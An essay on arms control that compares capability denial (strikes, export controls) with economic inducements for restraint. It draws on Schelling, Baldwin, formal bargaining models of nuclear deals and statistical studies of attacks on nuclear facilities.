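# Removing capability or paying for restraint: which better secures compliance with arms control

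## The question and its terms

Arms control means limiting, by treaty or by force, the weapons that states hold or could build. Often one government, perhaps the victor in a war or the stronger party in a rivalry, wants another state to stay unarmed, and that state has its own reasons for wanting weapons. The stronger government can deny it the means to arm by dismantling factories, bombing reactors, or refusing to sell materials and machines. It can also change the motive by using aid, trade, fuel or the end of an embargo to make restraint worth more than arming. After the Second World War, American officials considered both approaches for Germany, in the Morgenthau Plan to strip out its industry and the Marshall Plan to pay for its recovery. The same choice now arises over the advanced AI chips that American firms may sell to China.

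Removing a rival's military capability is a very old practice. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay on why states negotiate over weapons, lists Sparta's destruction of Athens's walls and navy, Rome's disarming of Carthage, and the Treaty of Versailles's limits on the German army after the First World War. The essay treats these as arms control for advantage, in which one side uses the limits to stay ahead. Other agreements aim at disarmament for its own sake, or at stability, which means restricting weapons that reward whoever strikes first. Governments have often pursued several of these aims in one treaty, so the parties to a treaty need not share the same purpose.

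### Denial, inducement and the policies around them

Capability denial means removing, destroying or withholding the means to build a weapon or technology, whether or not the target consents. An economic inducement is a benefit, such as aid, trade, fuel, technology or investment, that one state gives or promises in return for restraint.

The distinction between removing capability and paying for restraint rests on one made by Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he separates taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking it means overcoming the opponent's strength and can ignore his wishes, while making him give it has to take account of what he wants and fears. Force alone can therefore achieve only what needs no collaboration. An air raid can wreck a plant,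 but the engineers will reveal where they stored the spare parts, and the government will open the next site to inspectors, only if they prefer to cooperate.

Sanctions are economic punishment for conduct. A boycott of a country's oil, for example, is meant to hurt its government enough to change its mind. A ban on selling it parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, keeps it from getting the parts whether or not it changes its mind. Newspapers call both measures sanctions, but the ban on parts is denial. Military action has the same ambiguity, and Schelling observes that the difference between denial and coercion there lies as often in the intent as in the instrument. Bombing a reactor is denial if the aim is to get rid of the reactor, and coercion if the aim is to frighten the owner into giving up everything else.

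Deterrence leaves the target's capability in place and threatens harm if it arms or attacks. A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state against attack, which weakens one of its reasons for wanting weapons. Like an economic inducement, the guarantee is a benefit, but it offers protection rather than wealth. It is also hard to make believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling points out that persuading others that one would fight abroad, despite great sacrifice and risk, takes more than an army. A government must also intend to fight and convince others that it will.

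The United States has used nearly all of these tools against the spread of nuclear weapons, and they can interfere with each other. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) note in *The End of Inhibition* that an alliance may reassure the ally while giving the ally's enemy a new reason to arm. They describe a similar tension in civil nuclear cooperation, in which a country that supplies reactors and training gains leverage over the buyer's programme but also spreads knowledge that the buyer can later use to build weapons. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so a government that pays for restraint by supplying reactors may be adding to the capability it fears.

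Denial also varies in how far the target agrees to it. A rival imposes denial when it bombs the target's plant or refuses to export to the target. It is denial by consent when the target itself shuts the plant, ships its material abroad or accepts a ceiling on its forces. Consent can bring inspectors and records, whereas a government that imposes denial without occupying the country has to judge the results from satellites and spies. Many cases fall between the two. Japan signed the interwar naval treaties, yet *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes their ten-to-six ratio as imposed on it by Britain and the United States, and adds that Japan later cheated on its commitments.

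### Why a reward is not a threat in reverse

In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that promising a target $100 for complying is a different policy from threatening to take $100 for refusing, even though refusing leaves the target $100 worse off than complying in both cases. "Positive sanctions" was his term for rewards. In his view, whether something counts as a reward depends on what the target expected when the attempt to influence it began. For example, a $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who expected $200.

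Under this definition, lifting sanctions in return for restraint is an inducement, because the sanctions have already made the target worse off and a return to normal trade looks like a gain. Baldwin compares this to rocking a boat and then offering to stop if the other passenger will row. The target may still see only the punishment, however, and the offer is worth little if the target expects the sanctions to collapse soon anyway.

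Expectations matter just as much for the timing of payments. A country that has received free fuel every winter for ten years counts on it, so a cut-off would hurt as a punishment would. Continuing payments thus give the payer leverage that grows as the target comes to rely on them, provided that the payer's domestic politics allow them to continue. A one-off payment, such as cancelling a debt, gives the payer no such leverage once it is made.

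Paid dismantlement mixes the categories more thoroughly. After the Cold War, the United States spent money on securing nuclear materials in the former Soviet Union, and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar led support for the effort in Congress. When a foreign government pays a state to cut up missiles or close a plant, the transaction is both denial by consent and an economic inducement, because the state loses the means and gains something for agreeing. A researcher who has to count it under only one category will make that category look more effective than it is.

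Baldwin's best-known point is that a successful promise usually costs the sender more than a failed one, whereas a threat is usually more expensive if the target defies it. If, for example, a threat and a promise would each cost the sender 100 to carry out, and each succeeds nine times in ten, the threat costs an average of 10 because the sender carries it out only in the one failure. The promise costs an average of 90 because the sender has to honour it in all nine successes. A sender who is unsure of the odds will therefore tend to make threats larger and promises smaller. Baldwin assumes here that the size of a threat or promise does not affect whether the target believes it, which he admits is questionable in other settings.

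The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of maintaining the ability to threaten. Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, put annual American defence spending at close to $300 billion, compared with less than $10 billion for diplomacy and other non-military tools. Not all of that defence spending supports threats, but even a threat that is never carried out depends on forces that must be funded every year. With imposed denial, the sender bears the cost of the raid or the lost exports whether or not the policy works, and may have to pay again if the target rebuilds.

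Several of Baldwin's other hypotheses bear directly on arms control:

- A target that complies only from fear has no reason to comply where it can avoid detection, so threats need more monitoring than promises. A target that wants a reward has some reason to show its compliance, but it may falsify the evidence, and the payer still has to check.
- A state with a reputation for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents.
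- Punishment leaves what Baldwin calls a scar, an unwillingness to cooperate later, while rewards tend to make later cooperation easier.

He listed fourteen such differences and called them tentative. He had reached them through deduction, intuition, and borrowing from psychology and other fields, without systematic data on how states behave.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when two sides fail to reach a deal they both prefer because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Courts enforce contracts within a country, but there is usually nobody to enforce agreements between governments.

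Suppose a state is two years from building a nuclear weapon, and its rival is stronger for now. Both would rather settle their disputes than fight. The rising state promises to make no new demands once it has the weapon, but both governments know it will then be able to press for more at little risk. The rival may therefore launch a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop another state from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. This can happen even if neither government is mistaken about the other or unusually aggressive. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), stresses that the declining state need not expect an invasion to attack; it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several versions of the problem to large and rapid shifts in power, and a forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to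 war*, applies the reasoning to a race for advanced AI.

Fearon also writes that the rising state may avoid the attack by limiting the sources of its new strength or transferring them to others. This is denial by consent, and it shows why a government might accept limits without being paid to do so.

Giving up strength also creates a commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and war followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. A state that gives up a weapons programme likewise has less to bargain with afterwards, and the other side may then stop the aid, raise its demands or attack. The state therefore needs an assurance, which is a promise that nobody will punish or attack it if it complies. Schelling makes the same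 point about threats in general, that someone who expects to suffer whatever he does has no reason to give way.

The payer also has reason to worry, because it cannot easily recover its money if the target secretly starts again. Both worries grow with time. Anderson and colleagues argue that because nuclear weapons could strengthen a state indefinitely, it will give them up only if it expects the United States to honour its side over the long term. That expectation is harder to sustain when successive presidents disagree about such deals. Imposed denial requires no trust at the time of the raid, but it does not commit the target to not rebuilding afterwards.

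### Three measures of success

Whether any of these policies "worked" depends on what one measures.

Compliance means doing what an agreement or demand requires while it is in force. Remaining capability is what the target could still build. It includes latency, the ability to produce a weapon fairly quickly without having produced one. Latency can survive in trained people and drawings after the buildings are gone. Durable restraint means not arming even after the pressure, inspection or payment has ended or weakened.

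A state can do well on one measure and badly on another. It might obey a ten-year limit, train its engineers throughout, and build a weapon in the eleventh year. It would have complied fully, but its latency would have grown and its restraint would not have lasted. Another state might breach its obligations by turning inspectors away, even though it has no capability left to inspect. Durable restraint is the hardest of the three to observe, because nobody can see it while the payments or inspections continue. A permanent subsidy might keep a state unarmed for fifty years without revealing what it would do if the payments stopped. That may be good enough for the payer, but it reflects the payer's persistence as much as the target's own restraint.

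Researchers have often treated these outcomes as the same. Nossal (1989), writing on sanctions as punishment, quotes a definition of success that covers changes in a target's "policies, capabilities or government". Under that definition, a sanction that slows a weapons programme and one that persuades a government to abandon it would both count as successes, though the slowed programme may speed up again as soon as trade resumes. In Schelling's example, locking up many criminals is a success if jail is meant to keep them off the streets, but a sign of failure if it is meant to frighten people out of crime. Likewise, each wrecked plant is evidence that a policy of denial is working, but evidence against a policy of threatening to wreck plants.

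In his later article Baldwin adds that success comes in degrees, that costs must be counted, and that a success rate means nothing without a rate for the alternatives. One quantitative study had put the success rate of economic sanctions at 35 per cent, which many scholars considered low. Baldwin replies that a baseball player who hits safely 35 per cent of the time is having an excellent season, and that nobody had worked out the comparable figure for force or diplomacy.

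### Selection effects

Success rates alone would not show which policy works better. Suppose a government offers money to ten states that only weakly want weapons, and eight comply. It bombs ten others that are determined to arm, and three comply. Payment succeeds 80 per cent of the time and bombing 30 per cent, but the gap may be due to how much the states wanted weapons rather than to the policies.

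This is because the record does not show what the twenty states would have done if left alone. Perhaps eight of the weakly motivated states would have dropped their programmes anyway and all ten determined states would have continued, in which case the money changed nothing and the bombing stopped three programmes. Or perhaps only two of the weakly motivated states and three of the determined ones would have dropped their programmes anyway, in which case the money stopped six programmes and the bombing stopped none. Both possibilities fit the record exactly. Even if we knew which was true, we would not know how the determined states would have responded to an offer of money, because none of them received one.

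This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when harder cases get one policy and easier cases another. Baldwin would correct for it by weighting results by how much the target had at stake, as judges in competitive diving weight a score by the difficulty of the dive. Diving judges have an agreed table of difficulty, but analysts must infer a government's determination to arm, often from how it responded to the policy being evaluated.

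Selection can begin before a policy takes effect. In an article on when economic sanctions work, Sprinz and co-authors report that some scholars find a markedly higher success rate for threatened sanctions than for imposed ones. One likely reason is that targets willing to give in do so at the threat, so governments end up imposing sanctions on the stubborn ones.

Payments may not always go to the easy cases, either. Baldwin hypothesized in a 1971 article that a government has more reason to choose promises over threats when it thinks its chances of success are poor, because it does not have to pay a promised reward if the target refuses. If governments do behave this way, hard cases will be overrepresented in the record of inducements, and a simple count of successes will make payment look less effective than it is.

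## What bargaining models predict

Selection effects don't arise within a formal model, because the modeler sets how badly the target wants weapons and then changes only the policy. Game theorists assume that each government chooses its best response to what the other will do. They can then work out which bargains would last between two such governments and why others would break down. Finding out how often real governments behave this way requires historical evidence.

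### Payment without an enforcer

In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), William Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, uses a model to show that concessions can persuade a state to give up a nuclear programme. He recalls that he set out to prove the opposite, after watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept such a deal. Existing theories held that strong states concede only to power, which suggested that a state without weapons would get nothing.

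He calls these deals "butter-for-bombs" agreements. The game in his chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* has two players, a state that might arm (the target) and a rival that would lose from it (the payer). They go through the same steps in every period:

1. The payer offers the target a share of whatever the two are disputing.
2. The target accepts the share, goes to war, or starts building weapons at a cost to itself.
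3. If the target builds, the payer sees this and decides whether to attack before the weapons are ready.
4. If the payer holds back, the target becomes armed and bargains from then on with more power.

In this model, the payer and the target can bargain indefinitely, and the outcome depends on the costs. If the payer's threat to attack is believable, or if building weapons would cost the target more than they would bring, the target does not build and gets nothing extra. Otherwise, the payer immediately offers a concession matched to the value of the programme, and the target accepts it.

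If the payments recur, the deal needs no outside enforcement because each side can punish the other. A target that builds has to pay for the weapons, and a payer that stops paying will soon face an armed rival. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an earlier version of the model, notes that the target expects compensation in every period, but its restraint also compensates the payer each time.

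### The price of restraint in numbers

This simplified model uses invented numbers and leaves out war at first. Two states divide something worth 1 every year. One of them, the target, can insist on a share of 0.3 if it is unarmed and 0.6 if it is armed. Both states value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor, d). A benefit of 1 a year for ever is then worth 10 today, of which 9 comes from next year onwards. Building weapons takes one year and costs the target k, once.

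Suppose the payer offers a share x every year. The target collects this year's x whether or not it starts building, so its choice depends on the later years. Those years are worth 9x if it complies and 9 × 0.6 − k = 5.4 − k if it builds. The target therefore complies if x is at least 0.6 − k/9. For any discount factor d, the smallest share that secures compliance is 0.6 − k(1 − d)/d.

There is also a limit to what the payer will offer. If it offers only the basic 0.3, it keeps 0.7 this year while the target builds and 0.4 a year afterwards, which is worth 4.3 in total. Paying x every year leaves it with 10(1 − x), which exceeds 4.3 only if x is below 0.57. The target's price falls to 0.57 when k reaches 0.27.

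| Building cost k | Share that buys restraint | Result | Target's total | Payer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.578 | Payer refuses, target builds | 5.50 | 4.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.567 | Payer pays | 5.67 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 0.489 | Payer pays | 4.89 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 0.378 | Payer pays | 3.78 | 6.22 |
| 2.7 or more | 0.300 | No payment needed | 3.00 | 7.00 |

When the two states make a deal, they share the money the target saves by not buying weapons. At k = 1, they have a total of 10 with a deal and 9 without one. The payer gets 0.81 of the difference and the target gets 0.19.

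Capability denial raises k in the example. Export controls, for instance, may force a state to make its own centrifuge parts at greater expense. As k rises, a payment first becomes possible, then cheaper, and finally unnecessary. The example also gives a rough estimate of what denial is worth. Raising k from 1 to 2 is worth 1.11 to the payer, so the payer should buy controls that achieve this for less than 1.11 and otherwise keep paying the higher share.

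A target may even welcome a little denial. When k rises from 0.2 to 0.3, both states gain because the payer now finds a deal worthwhile. Spaniel (2016) reported in a Stanford talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, that raising the cost of building often makes both sides better off. Duck of Minerva explains that a state that could build a bomb too cheaply would have so much bargaining power that its rival would lose interest in making concessions. Further increases in k hurt the target, however. It loses 1.11 when k rises from 1 to 2, so it would probably accept some limits and resist others.

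The target still wants weapons in all of these cases, and it builds them if the payments end or if the export controls lapse and k falls. The model therefore explains how compliance can continue for a very long time, but it does not predict restraint that would outlast the payments or controls.

The result also depends on the payer being patient. If a government facing the next election values next year half as much as this year, the most it will pay in the example is 0.45, which is less than the 0.489 that the target requires at k = 1. The two countries might therefore fail to reach a deal even if both would gain from it over twenty years.

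More than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as have done so. Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, writes that agreements explain the discrepancy. This seems too strong, because his model includes two other reasons for restraint. Some of those states may have found weapons too expensive for what they would bring, and others may have feared an attack. Counting unarmed states does not show which reason applied to each, although statistical tests can help.

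### A preventive strike in place of payment

Now suppose the payer can attack. An armed target would take an extra 0.3 from the payer every year, starting next year, a loss worth 2.7 today. If a strike would permanently prevent that loss and the payer would lose less than 2.7 by striking, the payer will strike when it sees the target start building. A target that knows this does not start, so the payer gets restraint without paying or fighting.

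*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) makes the same two comparisons in a two-period model. It compares the discounted gain from arming with the cost of building the weapons and with the cost of preventive war. A payer will spend more to prevent a larger shift in power. Payment is therefore most likely where weapons would help the target enough to be worth building, but not so much that the payer would rather fight.

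This result depends heavily on the payer seeing the programme in time. According to Duck of Minerva, the model rules out secret work and underground plants. The result also depends on how long a strike's effects last. If bombing only postpones the armed settlement by three years, the avoided losses are worth about 0.73, which is less than the strike's cost of 1, so the threat to strike is no longer believable.

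A state in danger of attack can also consent to limits on its own capability, as Fearon described. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives demilitarized zones and abandoned arms programmes as examples. In these cases the state accepts the limits to avoid war, though a payment might also have secured its agreement.

The timing of threats can also wreck a deal. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a payer that cannot credibly attack today but will be able to later. The state receiving the payments expects them to stop once the threat becomes believable, so it builds weapons while it is safe to do so. His example is the Soviet Union, which acquired the bomb in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to fight a preventive war, but Moscow had reason to worry about what Washington might do later.

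Denial that the target can see coming may also make restraint impossible to buy, although denial already in place makes it cheaper. In his Stanford talk, Spaniel argued that if a state expects to lose the ability to build weapons, its rival will promise to keep paying and then stop once the state can no longer build. In the example, suppose k is 1 this year and new controls will put weapons permanently out of reach next year. Building now brings the target 4.4 in later years, compared with 2.7 if it waits and falls back to the basic share. The target collects this year's offer in either case, so no offer this year, however large, can change its decision.

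A deal that requires the target to dismantle everything runs into a version of this problem. Suppose the target sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the payments will end. If it can still build weapons afterwards, its price at k = 1 rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. If dismantlement has removed that option, its price rises to 0.70, more than the 0.6 it could demand with weapons. Even this may be too optimistic, since the payer has little reason besides its reputation to keep paying a disarmed target. The target can trust the payments if it keeps some latent capability, but that capability worries the payer.

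### Early deals and late deals

Real weapons programmes take many years, and the terms on offer change during that time. Bas and Coe (2018) model a state whose programme may progress while a rival tries to stop it. They conclude that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. In the simplified example, by contrast, saving the cost of building weapons was enough to make a deal worthwhile.

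They find that deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success. Cheating on an early deal brings sanctions, while cheating on a late one brings immediate conflict. Despite this harsher punishment, the late deal has to be more generous. The simplified example suggests one reason, which is that a target demands more when it has less left to spend. A target with a total building cost of 2 would accept a share of 0.378 at the start, but would require 0.544 once it had spent 1.5.

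The prospect of a generous late deal can prevent an early one. If the target expects better terms when it has nearly built a bomb, it will refuse the first offer and continue its program. The payer might like to rule out a late deal in advance, but once the target is close to a bomb, the payer may prefer paying to fighting, and the target can foresee this. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

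*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) includes an earlier version of this work, also written with Bas. In that model, the rival cannot see exactly how far the programme has progressed. This can lead to bombs the rival did not expect, repeated crises, and preventive wars based on mistaken estimates, even though both sides act rationally. Much of the variation in outcomes comes from chance, such as when the engineers make a breakthrough and when the rival finds out. One long crisis may therefore be weaker evidence about the policies in use than it appears.

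Coe also argues that if preventive war became cheaper for the United States, other states could have less reason to start a programme, but Washington could also be less willing to offer inducements to states that had already started. The first effect reduces the risk of weapons or war and the second increases it. Coe built a model partly because verbal reasoning cannot show which effect is larger.

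In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) examines the same bargain from the target's side, arguing that a state seeking concessions must both threaten to build nuclear weapons and promise not to. Progress on the programme strengthens the threat but makes the promise harder to believe. The best time to bargain is when the state first acquires enrichment or reprocessing, the two technologies for producing a nuclear weapon's explosive material. Its threat is then credible, and inspections or other limits can still make its promise credible without being too burdensome. As the programme grows, those limits become more burdensome and the programme becomes harder to reverse.

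In the 1960s Japan, one of Volpe's main cases, played up the prospect of going nuclear to press the United States to return Okinawa. Volpe finds that Japan was willing to give assurances of restraint while its nuclear latency was low. Italy used similar hints to seek military assistance. By 1975 the CIA was predicting that more states close to having nuclear weapons would exploit that position in this way.

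In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argued that the United States should offer allies political, economic and military assistance before they build enrichment or reprocessing plants, because inducements are likely to succeed only at that stage. He considered Saudi Arabia and Jordan promising candidates, but thought Japan and South Korea were too far advanced. He also expected denying the technology to get harder as the American nuclear industry shrank, since France, Russia and eventually China could supply it on easier terms.

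Volpe disagrees with Bas and Coe about advanced programmes. In Bas and Coe's theory, a nearly finished programme earns the most generous deal, while Volpe sees diminishing returns as a programme advances. Both could be right if a state with an advanced programme receives a larger payment but has to give up more to make its promise believable. The outcome probably depends largely on whether outsiders can tell that the programme has stopped, which is easier when stopping means closing a large plant than sending a few engineers home.

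### Targets whose motives are hidden

Spaniel's basic model assumes that the payer knows what the target wants and what building would cost. In his Stanford talk, he considered a payer who is unsure of the target's abilities. The best offer may then carry some risk that the target builds. Suppose, in the simplified example, that the building cost k is either 1 or 2 and the payer must make a single fixed offer. An offer of 0.489 satisfies both kinds of target. An offer of 0.378 satisfies only the one with the higher cost, but saves the payer money if it is accepted. The payer does better with the low offer if it believes the chance of the higher cost is above 44 per cent. At even odds, the low offer is therefore the payer's best choice, even though the target will arm half the time.

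*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010) describes a government that can observe neither a target's motives nor whether the target has built nuclear weapons. A "motivated" target gains a lot from nuclear weapons, while a "normal" one gains nothing from keeping them. Only a motivated target's weapons worry the government. In the model's single round, the target decides whether to arm, and the government then either attacks or offers to pay for verified disarmament.

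No payment occurs when both sides behave predictably. A motivated target would not give up its weapons for less than they are worth to it, so the other government would make a serious offer only if it believed that such a target had armed. But if an offer were certain, the target could collect the money without spending anything on arms. The other government would realise that the target was unarmed and offer nothing. Payment occurs when the target's behaviour is unpredictable and the other government cannot be sure whether there are weapons to buy.

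An unarmed state gets nothing in this game because it has no later period in which to build weapons. In Spaniel's model, being able to build them next year is enough to get a payment. Which result applies therefore depends on whether the two governments expect to keep bargaining.

Hidden building also changes the effect of a threat to attack. If there is an even chance that the target is motivated, and the attacker would lose 0.3 by attacking an armed target, an attack is worthwhile when a motivated target's weapons would do at least 0.6 of harm and buying the target out would cost at least 0.3. A target that expects an attack arms even if it is the normal type, because weapons would help it in the war. Benson and Wen call this a nuclear security dilemma, in which each government reacts to its fear of the other and the threat produces the weapons it was supposed to prevent. Restraint keeps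 the target safe in Spaniel's model, where the payer can see whether the target is building, but not here, because the attacker cannot distinguish restraint from secret arming.

*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012) compares a game in which a government's arming is ambiguous with one in which inspectors can verify it. In most circumstances, inspections are more likely than ambiguity to lead to peace without weapons, and they make the other government more willing to pay for restraint. Payment and inspection support each other in this model, and the paper suggests that governments might pay countries to join an inspection regime.

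### Does payment reward arming?

A common objection to inducements is that they encourage the behaviour they are supposed to prevent. The target may push its programme forward to raise the price, or, as Baldwin warned, other states that see the payment may copy the behaviour.

The models give some support to the worry that a target will pursue a programme to extract payment. Coe concludes that some states may invest in a programme as much to secure a better deal as to obtain weapons. Spaniel would reply that a state can be paid for its ability to build, so it need not build anything to collect. Similarly, in Benson and Wen's one-round game, arming for certain to extract a payment is not a sensible strategy, but arming unpredictably can still bring in offers. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, however, a state that stays ambiguous gains no more from extortion than it could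 under inspections.

The practical answer is to pay early and keep k high. An offer made before a state has enrichment plants gives it less reason to build them. Volpe acknowledges that even an early offer carries a high risk of moral hazard, in which the promise of payment encourages the conduct the payer wants to avoid.

The worry about other states is harder to answer because these games have only two players. In the simplified example at k = 1, the payer gains 0.81 from making a deal, while the extra share it gives up is worth 1.89 over time. If the deal led just one more state that would otherwise have stayed out to demand the same terms, the payer would end up worse off than if it had refused the first target. Denial might limit this damage by raising the cost of building for everyone else. These models were not designed to test whether payments attract imitators, which is an empirical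 question.

### The assurance dilemma

Spaniel's strike threat works at no cost only if the target believes that restraint will keep it safe. In standard models the target always believes this, because an attack is costly and a payer that has got what it wanted has no reason to attack. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that real targets often doubt it. He notes that, despite American power, American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the count.

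Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this problem the assurance dilemma. Actions that make a threat more credible also weaken the promise to spare a target that complies. Suppose a government sees a 60 per cent chance of attack if it refuses a demand and a 10 per cent chance if it complies, so complying lowers its risk by 50 percentage points. Its rival then moves bombers nearby and talks about overthrowing it, and the government's estimates rise to 70 and 55 per cent. The threat is now more credible, but complying lowers the risk by only 15 points.

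He gives three main reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies, and pairs each with a remedy.

- The coercer may have several demands, so that sanctions imposed over a reactor stay in place because of a dispute over terrorism. It can tie each punishment to a single demand, so that a partial concession brings partial relief.
- Several governments may be making threats, and satisfying one may not stop another. The coercer has to show that it can control those who might spoil the deal.
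- A confession may reveal new misconduct and invite further threats. The coercer can tell the target what it already knows, so that admitting it gives nothing away.

In Pauly's account, assurances need not be perfect, because a target may accept a larger risk of betrayal if refusing would bring a more severe punishment. But he counts about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the United States' published national security strategies, which suggests that American planners give assurances little thought.

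His evidence comes from nuclear bargaining with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, four of at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop a programme. Changes within each case help to show why a government conceded when it did. But four cases cannot show how often assurance is the decisive obstacle, and a target that is also unwilling to give up its weapons has a strong incentive to say that it fears betrayal.

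The dilemma means that a strike threat has a drawback the simplified example leaves out, because the bombers that make payment unnecessary in the model may also persuade the target that it needs weapons. Ongoing benefits can help, since monthly fuel deliveries are better evidence of the payer's intentions than a statement. They are still weak evidence if the payer can stop deliveries once the target has dismantled its plant.

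### What inspectors reveal

Inspections would solve several of these problems. They let the payer tell restraint from secret arming, and they may make payment more attractive. Governments often do without them, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access may show an enemy how to attack it.

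In the model, one state may invest in arms, and the other may respond with costly measures such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed. If it stays closed, the other has to rely on spies, intercepted communications and satellites. Monitoring may miss an attempt to arm, but it never produces a false alarm. Without a deal, the first state stays closed and invests, and the other may respond by fighting or arming.

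Coe and Vaynman work out when a deal can survive without inspections. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the new weapons, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict. G is how much better off the state would be if it became armed than if it were caught, and k is again the cost of investing. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

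Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.05, G is 3 and S is 1. The deal holds only if the chance of detecting an attempt is at least 43 per cent. If spies and satellites give only a 20 per cent chance, the deal fails without inspections. If S is 2, a 9 per cent chance is enough. If S is 0.5, the deal fails even if every attempt is detected.

A larger benefit from peace can make up for weaker monitoring, but the payer cannot create that benefit just by offering more money. Payments share out the total saving from avoiding weapons and conflict. A payer that gave the target more than this saving would be worse off than without a deal and would stop paying.

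Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they can also affect the outcome of a war. They may include spies who recruit sources, plan coups or record the location of military bases. If these activities give the monitoring state a large enough advantage, it will break the deal and attack. Expecting this, the other state will refuse access. A state with no forbidden weapons may therefore keep inspectors out because it fears attack.

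Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad limits on arms would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements covered the building of large warships, which governments could check through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing military weaknesses in the records of nearly every superpower negotiation they studied, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse invented afterwards. The records cannot show how many more agreements the two sides would have signed if inspections had carried no military risk.

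## Statistical studies of weapons programmes and of peace after wars

Researchers who use historical data have few cases and, unlike game theorists, cannot stipulate a target's motives. Only a few dozen states have ever seriously explored building nuclear weapons, so a single crisis, or a judgement about whether a small research effort was a weapons programme, can change a result. Wars between states offer separate evidence on what happens after a victor disarms a loser or the two sides agree to limits.

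### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Their study therefore concerns remaining capability rather than restraint. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

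Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several of the wartime attacks. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear programme with heavy water, and set production back by a few months. In 1991 American bombers heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but others escaped entirely, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

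The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. In January 1993 the United States also fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant that had largely survived the Gulf War, and Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. If that counts as a peacetime strike, there are three cases, and bombing has a somewhat better record.

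Estimating the delay also requires guessing how fast the programme would have moved without the attack. Bombing can lead to other kinds of denial. After the Osirak raid, France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help the Iraqi programme, so part of the delay may have come from lost supplies.

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before it posed an imminent threat. Attacks that early have the weakest justification in international law and are the most likely to bring condemnation.

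States did not choose their targets at random. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including attacks that were only considered gives a fuller picture of which states become targets. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. President Kennedy considered several ways of attacking China's programme, including sending Taiwanese saboteurs.

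States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they expected the other state to use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. In the published version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) list earlier violent conflict between the two states among the reasons for such fears. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons, but Israel did not attack it, partly because the two had never fought a major war. The type of government also matters. According to Fuhrmann, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built the bomb.

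This selection biases the record in two directions. The targets were bitter rivals of their attackers and probably had strong reasons to rebuild, which makes bombing look less effective than it would be against a state with less reason to rebuild. But Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their programme at one main site, so a single raid could do unusual damage. Those raids therefore overstate what bombing would achieve against a large, dispersed programme.

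Fuhrmann and Kreps made this argument about Iran in 2012, adding that the country might have secret plants and had the engineers to rebuild quickly. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. That order of events fits the finding that attacks are more likely between states that have already fought.

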